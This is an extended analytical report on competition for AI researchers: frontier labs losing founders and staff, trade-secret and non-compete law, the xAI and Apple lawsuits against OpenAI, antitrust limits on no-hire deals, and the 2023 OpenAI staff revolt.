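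A one-day fall also reflects whatever else investors have learned. Economists who study such price moves first subtract what the share would probably have done anyway. For example, if the whole market fell by 1 per cent and Alphabet usually moves with it, 5 percentage points of a 6 per cent fall are left to explain. But the remainder still reflects all the news about the company. In June that news included a lukewarm response to Google's latest products, reports that it was struggling to sell its coding tools to businesses, and signs that Microsoft wanted a price war. Alphabet had also raised $141 billion since the previous October by borrowing and selling shares. In August investors learned about Hassabis and Dean on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of that fall to attribute to each.

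We can't use daily share prices to check whether the researchers' new employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, gained what Alphabet lost, because neither company was publicly traded in June or August.

The share price did not follow the quality of Google's models in October either. Google released Carbon, its first outright leader in about half a year, some three hours before Alphabet discussed its quarterly results with investors. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that the shares then fell by more than 10 per cent in late trading because advertising revenue had missed expectations by about $1.4 billion and the business had spent $9 billion more cash than it generated. The fall was bigger than the one in June.

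### Chips, cloud and distribution

Google could withstand a delay because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, rents out computing power and has products with billions of users. Hill-Smith told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic need to win on the quality of their models to survive, whereas Google could do very well in AI even without a leading model. Google's other businesses kept earning money during the months when Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue, and it had the chips to train a replacement.

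The reorganisation may have helped Google use those chips better. Kavukcuoglu kept his second job as chief AI architect for the whole company, so he can help settle disputes between teams over scarce TPUs. One engineer said Google usually responds to a failing project this way, by reorganising it and then changing who gets the computing power.

Google also has a financial interest in some of the companies its former researchers work for. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. If Google has kept its stake in Anthropic, it benefits a little from what Jumper, Adler and Pritzel achieve there.

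These advantages did not keep Google in front, though. It had the same chips, cloud business and users when it neglected coding. Its spending has also become a worry, as Alphabet spent more cash than it generated in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Its large user base is also harder to take advantage of than it looks. Carbon led the index, but developers found it two to four times slower than its predecessor, and Google was still working on a smaller version that it could afford to offer to a billion people.

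Google's money and chips gave it time to correct a bad decision and replace the people who left. A start-up might not have survived long enough to release its next model if it had lost its co-lead, its chief scientist and several senior researchers within two months, with its main product already late.

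## Can a company succeed around famous researchers, or without them?

Thinking Machines Lab, which lacked the protection Google had, lost four of its six co-founders between October 2025 and July 2026. It survived and released its first large model, but it has not reached the frontier. Several other start-ups have raised a billion dollars or more largely on their founders' reputations. Meanwhile, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have come close to the leaders with researchers who were mostly unknown abroad.

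### Money raised on a name

| Company and best-known founder | Money raised and valuation | Product | Founders who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Elon Musk | $20 billion in a round that closed in January 2026 | Grok models | At least six of 12 by February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | $1 billion in 2024; valued at about $32 billion in 2025 | None by May 2026 | Daniel Gross, to Meta |
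| Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati | About $2 billion in 2025, at $10 billion before the investment | None when it raised the money; two since | Four of six |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | $1.1 billion in 2026; valued at $5.1 billion | None at launch | None known |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | About $1 billion in March 2026, at $3.5 billion before the investment | None at launch | None known |
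| Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean | Undisclosed | None at launch | None known |

Only xAI had a leading model to sell when it raised the money shown. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and left DeepMind after nearly 13 years, Nolan reports. LeCun's company works on world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Sutskever has said his company might release nothing until it makes a fundamental breakthrough in controlling powerful AI, Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Until it releases something, outsiders can hardly judge whether his investors chose well.

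Discovery Loop had even less to show. Dean and his three co-founders launched it in August 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), names Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Jacobs writes in *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop* that Radical had seen the founders' presentation only a few weeks earlier. Dean posted on launch day that the company still had to find an office and hire its founding team (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). The investors were backing a plan to automate experiments and four people who had worked together for 14 to 30 years.

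Such bets can make sense even if most of them fail. Thinking Machines has been seeking money at a valuation of $40 billion, and Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. If Thinking Machines has a 3 per cent chance of becoming worth as much as Anthropic and will otherwise be worth nothing, $40 billion is a fair price, ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares it issues. A high valuation therefore doesn't mean investors expect the founders to succeed.

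### Thinking Machines before the exits

Murati's company began with a founding team of 42. In mid-2025 it raised its first $2 billion in what was then Silicon Valley's largest seed round, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the company's value before the investment. The often-quoted $12 billion includes the $2 billion raised.

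Meta wanted to buy Mira Murati's company or, failing that, hire its staff. According to The Next Web (2026), Zuckerberg offered roughly $1 billion for the company. That figure is hard to believe because investors valued the company at ten times as much, and it may be a confused account of the disputed $1 billion pay offer to Andrew Tulloch. Meta also made large offers to several researchers that summer. According to Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*, all of them refused, and Murati sent her staff a flattering news report about Meta's attempt to recruit them.

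In October the company released Tinker, a tool for adapting open models to particular tasks, and Tulloch left for Meta. His exit did not deter investors at first. By November Thinking Machines was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*.

### The disputed exits of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and a co-founder. An hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that OpenAI had hired Zoph, another co-founder, Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Several of the start-up's investors told The Information that the news was a complete surprise to them.

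The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati told staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a person familiar with the situation. A source quoted in WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* said that Thinking Machines' leaders believed he had committed serious misconduct the year before, and that Murati fired him before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that the hiring had been in progress for weeks, that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment. The allegation rests on anonymous sources.

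A third account describes a struggle for control. *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, reports that the three men told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and asked her to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with how little he had been getting done. By then the three had talked to OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

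These accounts are largely compatible. Murati may have had her own reasons for dismissing a man who was already preparing to leave. A quarrel over direction and an offer to all three can explain why Metz and Schoenholz went with Zoph, while her complaint about him, justified or not, can't. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the exits, citing "insane packages". The researcher also said the company had since dealt with earlier frustration about its product plans.

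Two more people resigned the next day. Four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

OpenAI did not keep Zoph or Metz for long. It put Zoph in charge of selling AI to businesses, but Field's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* reports that he has already left. The anonymous former OpenAI researcher suspected that Simo had acted partly to spoil Thinking Machines' fundraising. That is one person's guess, but the hiring harmed Thinking Machines more lastingly than it helped OpenAI.

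### A third of the founding team

By May, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, as Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) found from LinkedIn profiles and four sources. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. One source said that some offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years.

The start-up's share scheme partly explains the timing. Like many young companies, the start-up used a one-year cliff, so someone promised 4,000 shares over four years would own none after 11 months and 1,000 after 12. Because the founding team had joined at about the same time, many of its members reached the cliff within a few months of one another and could leave with some shares just as rivals were bidding for them. One pay consultant told Business Insider that some in the field now want the cliff to come after five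 years, though few people with other offers would accept that.

Thinking Machines was also hiring, and its staff had grown to more than 150, over three times the original team. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, joined from Meta and became chief technology officer, and Kenny Yu joined from Meta's TBD Lab. The head of Axiom Math, another AI start-up, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tried hardest to hire her company's researchers.

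The remaining team could still build a large model. In July the company released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch that anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. That is serious engineering for a company of this size. But according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company conceded that Inkling was not the best model available and offered it to businesses as something to adapt.

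Less than two weeks later, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She wrote that the stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", and that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any time in her life (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). Those seven months began around the time Zoph and Metz left. The timing may be a coincidence, but when two of five remaining founders leave, the other three usually have to take over some of their work. Weng's return to OpenAI left only two of the original six co-founders, Murati and John Schulman (虎嗅网, *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI*, 2026).

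Investors still did not give up on Thinking Machines Lab. In September it was in talks to raise $5–6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia providing about half, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its investors. The company was still preparing the round in early November, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

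A $40 billion valuation would be four times what Thinking Machines was worth in 2025, which is remarkable for a company that had lost most of its founders. But it would also be a fifth less than the company had hoped for a year earlier, while Anthropic's value rose several-fold. The departures probably explain part of the shortfall, though Inkling's modest standing could too. Nvidia's interest is weak evidence of confidence in the remaining team, because Thinking Machines would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

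### Why one exit leads to another

In a young company, each person's shares are valuable mainly if the others stay. Suppose three researchers each hold shares that will be worth $20 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, each researcher's shares are worth $10 million on average, so all three turn down a rival's offers of $9 million, $7 million and $5 million.

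Then a technical leader leaves, and the chance of success falls to 40 per cent. The shares are now worth $8 million, so the researcher with the $9 million offer leaves too. If each departure lowers the chance by another 10 percentage points, the shares fall to $6 million and the second researcher accepts an offer of $7 million. They then fall to $4 million, and the third accepts $5 million. Once the rival has paid enough to hire the leader, it gets all three researchers without raising their offers.

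Employees of a start-up have more reason than Google's to watch who is leaving. The same exit would hardly affect the finances of colleagues at Google, because they hold shares in a much larger business and can sell them on any trading day.

A company can replace people who leave, and Thinking Machines did so well enough to keep going. A start-up can also lose a founder and keep the person its investors were backing. Sutskever stayed at Safe Superintelligence when Gross, its chief executive, left.

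Established rivals can also offer researchers more computing power. Nvidia gives big buyers priority when it allocates chips. By November 2026, Thinking Machines had raised or was trying to raise a total of $7–8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Kahn and Goldman note, however, that a start-up without customers can use nearly all its chips for research, whereas established developers need many of theirs to serve users.

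xAI is a useful comparison because it lost founders but never lacked chips. Musk and 11 others started it in 2023, and at least half of the 12 had gone by February 2026, around the time SpaceX bought it. Yet that August the head of Artificial Analysis still ranked xAI's best model ahead of anything Google had on general release. Musk's ability to raise money and build data centres quickly evidently mattered more to xAI than keeping its founding scientists. It also suggests that Thinking Machines' lack of computing power may have held it back as much as the exits did.

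Anthropic stands out as a success among companies founded by well-known researchers, and Siegler singles it out as the exception to the pattern of co-founders leaving. All seven of its founders have stayed. That may have helped the company succeed, but its success also gave them a strong reason to stay.

### What DeepSeek's authors had in common

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have reached the level just below the leaders. Kahn and Goldman observe that these companies compete with American models but recruit from a different pool of people. Language, visas, family ties and Chinese limits on some researchers' travel keep the two labour markets partly separate.

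In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the education and careers of the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had trained in China, and more than half had never studied or worked elsewhere. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, but most of them had returned to China.

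DeepSeek deliberately built its team without famous researchers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from abroad. He said the 50 best people in the field might not be in China, but the company could perhaps train such people itself.

The study counts authors but does not measure what each contributed. If a handful of the roughly 200 made most of the important decisions, the backgrounds of the rest are weak evidence about that handful. DeepSeek also recruits heavily from the best universities of a country with 1.4 billion people, so its young staff are unproven but very carefully selected.

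These companies were not far behind the leaders in 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 tied with Meta's July model and was likewise at least three months behind. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four points behind the leader. The gap may have grown again in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models.

### China's own stars

Chinese companies also employ elite researchers, and some of their most senior people came from American laboratories or universities. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind, and in 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

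Chinese companies also compete hard for one another's staff, and teams other than ByteDance's Seed division have lost people too. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2, joined the phone maker Xiaomi, and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026. Headhunters in China describe much the same scarcity of researchers as recruiters in California, though pay is lower in China.

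China also has star researchers, but it developed many of them recently and at home. Several Chinese companies let young, little-known researchers work on large models, then had to compete with rivals to keep them. This suggests that a company can develop elite researchers instead of hiring them from the current leaders, but it doesn't show that a company can succeed without any.

### Following the frontier and setting it

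A company that follows a leader already knows which research directions work, because the leader has found out. In September 2024 OpenAI showed its first reasoning model without explaining in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. Its researchers had to work out the method, but they did not have to wonder whether the approach would work.

Research taste matters less to a company that is following others. A follower needs people who can carry out a difficult experiment well, but has less need for people who could have picked the right experiment in the first place. Followers can also study their competitors' papers and open models, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones.

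Following the leading companies is still hard. Before its hiring campaign, Meta could read the same papers as DeepSeek and had far more chips and a large staff, yet Llama 4 was disappointing. A wide pool of competent people is therefore not enough without good judgment somewhere in the organisation. Chinese developers have also introduced new methods as well as copying existing ones. DeepSeek's V2 introduced a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text, which Moonshot later used in Kimi K2.

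On this evidence, a company content to be a few months behind can replace expensive stars with a strong, well-organised pool of lesser-known researchers, but nobody has yet shown that a company can lead this way. The Chinese record is inconclusive on this point because American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which might well trail by a few months even with the best researchers in the world.

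## What knowledge leaves with a researcher, and what can the law stop?

A company behind the leaders can study their papers and open models, but it learns more by hiring someone who did the work. In California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, that person can usually quit and join a rival right away. The law lets her use her skill and experience in the new job, but not her old employer's secrets.

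### Skills, secrets and failed experiments

American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential and it is valuable because competitors do not know it. A researcher who moves to a rival takes several kinds of knowledge with her:

| What she has | May she use it at a rival? |
|---|---|
| Programming skill, published methods, general experience | Yes |
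| Research taste | Yes, even though she developed it at her old employer's expense |
| Memory of a confidential experiment that failed | Often not, but a breach is very hard to detect |
| The exact data mix of an unreleased model | No, even if she knows it by heart |
| Code, documents and data files | No |

Failed experiments are the hardest case. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' laws, costly research proving that a process does not work can be a trade secret. But a researcher cannot forget what she has seen. Suppose her new colleagues propose a $14 million experiment that failed at her last company. If she tells them how it failed, she may be disclosing a secret. She could say only that she doubts it will work, but that judgment comes partly from the same failure. Either way, her new employer saves $14 million by not running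 the experiment, and there is no evidence for a court because the experiment never took place.

### How much do companies learn by hiring?

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what companies gain from the knowledge that new employees bring. They used 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and counted people as AI workers if their job title or description contained certain keywords. That gave about 1.2 million people, or 0.2 per cent of the total. They then traced these workers' moves from 15,964 employers to listed companies. Of the 3,502 listed companies in the sample, 2,189 had hired at least one AI worker.

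For each listed company, Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the places it had hired from in the past five years, weighted by the number of AI workers who came from each. If a company hired three people from an employer where 2 per cent of staff worked on AI and one from an employer where 10 per cent did, its AI pool was:

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

They then compared companies' sales, adjusting for materials, capital, the number of AI workers and other staff, the industry and the year. Companies with a larger AI pool sold slightly more. The estimated effect was about 0.5 per cent, which in this kind of model means doubling the AI pool goes with roughly 0.35 per cent more sales from the same inputs.

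Earlier studies put the equivalent effect for information technology (IT) workers at 2 to 3 per cent. The total effect of AI hiring was much smaller, but Wang and colleagues describe it as two to three times larger relative to the number of workers. IT workers make up about 2 per cent of the workforce, and AI workers a tenth of that. Dividing each effect by the group's share of the workforce gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, so the rounded figures support a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.5.

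The gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at "flat and lean" companies. Lean companies test prototypes and run many experiments, and flat ones have few layers of management. When Wang and colleagues included both traits in their analysis, only flatness still had a clear effect. They think AI workers at such companies have broader jobs and so learn more that is useful elsewhere. People hired from these companies also got larger pay rises when they moved.

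However, the study measures flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. The result may mean that people from large companies bring more useful knowledge, which is almost the opposite of what the study's title suggests.

Well-run companies may also sell more and hire from better places. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but should not directly affect the hiring company's sales. The effect remained positive, although they trusted only its direction, not its size. The study is good evidence that useful knowledge moves with people, but it covers ordinary AI workers at listed companies, so it can't show what a technical leader takes from OpenAI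 to Meta.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, with few exceptions, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses that employees signed in other states.

Some American states let a company argue that a former employee in a very similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California's courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in such disputes. Under Californian law, the old employer has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Possessing a secret is not misappropriation, however likely the person is to use it later.

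British courts enforce non-competes if they are no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Employers there also use garden leave, a notice period during which they pay a departing employee but keep them from working. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes for some of its British staff, commonly six months for people who worked on Gemini and up to a year for senior researchers. Google said it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees were contacting him every week to ask how to escape their non-competes.

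Delaying a researcher's move to a rival is most effective when her knowledge goes out of date quickly. If her memory of failed experiments would save the rival $70 million today, and that value halves every six months, it will be worth $17.5 million after a year of garden leave. Her research taste will last longer, though a year away from large experiments may dull it too.

The delay also makes DeepMind less attractive to join. A researcher who can choose between London and San Francisco has reason to prefer a job she can leave freely, and a start-up may not be able to wait a year for her. In November 2025 the British government consulted on reforms ranging from a limit on the length of non-competes to a complete ban.

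### xAI's failed case against OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company accused him of uploading its entire source code to a personal account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of shares and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models.

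A court temporarily barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also began a criminal investigation. A lawyer at Beck Reed Riden explained that Li's answers in the civil case could help prosecutors, while xAI could use his silence against him.

xAI sued OpenAI itself a month later. Eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and it accused two of them, including Li, of taking confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, because xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI but not anything that OpenAI had done wrong. xAI tried again with new allegations about the hiring process, and in June Lin dismissed the case without allowing another attempt. She wrote that employers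 could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

xAI's success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the court order kept him from starting work, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets had influenced OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compare this with a 2019 dispute in which WeRide, a self-driving car start-up, accused its former chief executive of copying its code for a new company. The new company showed advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after another WeRide executive had left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them so quickly, and this persuaded the judge to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that applies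 until the trial.

Rapid progress is weaker evidence of theft against a frontier developer. Google's best Gemini 4 score rose by nine points in four weeks in the autumn of 2026, and nobody suggested theft. The law firm adds that even the developers do not fully understand how their models work, so they could not easily trace an ability back to a stolen file. That is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because OpenAI's code and experiment records could show whether its engineers had used xAI's files, even if the finished model could not. It is harder to find enough evidence to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to hand over those records.

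### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple has got further with the lawsuit it filed in July 2026 against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware business io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had spent 24 years at Apple. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the dispute is about the consumer devices OpenAI is developing, not AI models.

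Apple makes more specific claims about OpenAI's own conduct than xAI did. According to Fortune (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions. OpenAI denies misusing Apple's secrets and says Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

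Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to preserve copies of 14 employees' devices. At a hearing that month, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its secrets, but called Apple's request to inspect every device that held them a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) adds that OpenAI was asking the judge to dismiss the case.

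OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and had access to its hardware plans. It also says Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it hard to separate their own files from Apple's when they leave, so that Apple can accuse almost anyone of theft. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denies using the man to get OpenAI's information. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), Apple also says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

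About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, but their number is not evidence of wrongdoing. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and the company was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). Apple's lawyer told the judge that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples". Even if Apple wins everything it has asked for, most of the 400 can stay at OpenAI and use what they learned at Apple.

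### Antitrust law: no-hire agreements and license-and-hire deals

Companies could save a lot of money by promising not to recruit from one another. In the earlier example of two rivals who bid a researcher's pay up to $80 million, both would be better off if neither bid, but the researcher would lose most of that money. American antitrust law forbids such agreements for the same reason it forbids price fixing.

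In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled and agreed to stop. About 64,000 workers then brought their own case, and in 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. That was about $6,500 per worker before legal fees, probably much less than the companies had saved in pay for each of some of their best engineers. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes.

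A company may still decide on its own not to recruit from a rival or, like Anthropic, not to match a rival's offers. Two companies working on a joint project may also agree not to hire each other's staff, if the agreement is no broader than the project requires.

Antitrust authorities also worry about companies that hire too many people at once, because a license-and-hire deal can remove a competitor much as a merger would. Several authorities examined whether merger law applied to Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it did, because Microsoft had acquired Inflection's team and know-how, but cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

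The European Commission also regarded the deal as a kind of merger but could not review it. Inflection's sales were too small to trigger a review automatically, and Europe's highest court had just ruled that national authorities could not refer a deal to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. That November, Germany's competition authority likewise said that such a deal could count as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

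The press reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the Inflection deal and Amazon's deal with Adept, and that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said it would examine whether companies were using these deals to avoid merger review. No authority had blocked or reversed such a deal by then.

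An authority that did object would have trouble finding a remedy. It cannot make researchers go back to their old jobs the way it can make a company sell a factory it should not have bought. It could cancel the licence, but that would achieve little when the buyer mainly wanted the people. Reviewing the deal before it takes effect would work better, but these deals take effect within days.

### Secrecy inside the company

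Since a company can rarely stop a researcher from leaving, it may try to limit what she knows when she goes. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 10 per cent chance of joining a rival within a year, independently of the others. If five people know it, the chance that at least one joins a rival is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent, and if 50 know it, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

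Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic limits how many people know about each of its "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same computing power. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it.

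Such rules slow research. If one team does not know that another has already tried an idea and failed, it may repeat the work. Small groups also make the company more dependent on each member, because fewer colleagues can take over when one resigns.

Companies have also restricted what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategically important, and had added stages of approval. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

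A six-month delay in publication is long enough to protect a typical lead. But researchers build their reputations on published work, and other employers find it harder to judge someone who cannot publish. That may help DeepMind keep its current staff, since rivals are less likely to notice them, but restricting publication makes its jobs less attractive to new candidates and removes one of the main advantages that industrial laboratories had over start-ups.

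In China, government restrictions can have a similar effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent company. These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese researchers or learn from them at conferences. They may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, since they might not be able to leave again.

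### Does free movement help the field?

Supporters of free movement argue that it spreads good methods to companies that would otherwise waste money rediscovering them. Their favourite example is Silicon Valley, which became the centre of the computer industry in a state that does not enforce non-competes. But California also had excellent universities and plenty of investors, so this example proves little. The small gains that Wang and colleagues found are more systematic evidence, but the study measured only what the hiring company gained. There would be no gain to the economy as a whole if rivals lost as much.

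The opposing argument is that a company will spend less on research if its employees can take the results to a competitor. Liyan Shi tested this in *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (2023), a study of American executives. Non-competes made executives less likely to change jobs, and companies that could enforce them invested more. But they let companies charge for releasing people who would have been more productive elsewhere. When Shi weighed these effects in a model, the best policy was close to a complete ban.

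Executives are not AI researchers, and a frontier developer's investment consists much more of knowledge that employees can take with them when they leave. Even so, a company keeps part of the reward for a discovery after it leaks. In the earlier example of a method that saves $500 million a year, the company that found it still saves that money after a rival copies it, and loses only its lead. Competition may later force the company to pass some of the savings on to customers, but the research will still usually have been worth doing. Frontier developers also kept increasing their spending throughout the years when their researchers moved most freely.

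The loss is more serious for a company whose research has no other use. If a start-up spends its only $100 million discovering a method and then loses the people who understand it, it has no billion-dollar computing budget on which the method could save money. Free movement of researchers therefore favours the richest developers, which can both hire them and make the most of what they know.

The case for letting researchers move is stronger than the case for restricting them, but some of the benefit is lost when companies respond by keeping their research secret. If Google had kept the transformer secret instead of publishing it, its inventors could still have spread some of what they knew when they left, but only to the few companies that hired them or that they founded, and at the risk of a lawsuit.

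## How does the competition affect safety and employees' power?

Because researchers can usually join a rival right away, they can threaten to resign unless their employer changes course. The threat works if they would lose little by leaving and the company would lose more from their resignations than from giving in. Suppose 20 researchers object to a contract worth $300 million to their employer, and each resignation would cost it $50 million. If all 20 are sure to leave, the company stands to lose $1 billion and should drop the contract. It should keep the contract if only two would leave, which would cost it $100 million, or if it sees just a 20 per cent chance that all 20 will carry out their threat, which makes its expected loss $200 million.

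Researchers therefore need to act together and to be believed. A rival that has already promised them jobs helps with both.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. They could remove the chief executive without asking the staff or Microsoft, the biggest investor.

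By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former chairman, to run a new research unit. That day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that OpenAI's executives had already advised the directors to resign. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

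Microsoft's assurance removed most of the risk of signing. Each signature also made staying behind less attractive, because shares in a company without its staff would be worth very little. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back, besides any loyalty they felt. Business Insider later reported that many of them had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressured by colleagues to sign. The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not safely assume that it was. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports that even Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, signed the letter and expressed deep regret for his part.

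The other three directors held out at first. According to the letter, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) describes, the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Directors with a duty to humanity might prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one, but if they had let the company collapse, its researchers would have carried on at Microsoft, where no board with that duty could stop them. Noam Brown, who had joined OpenAI that year, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

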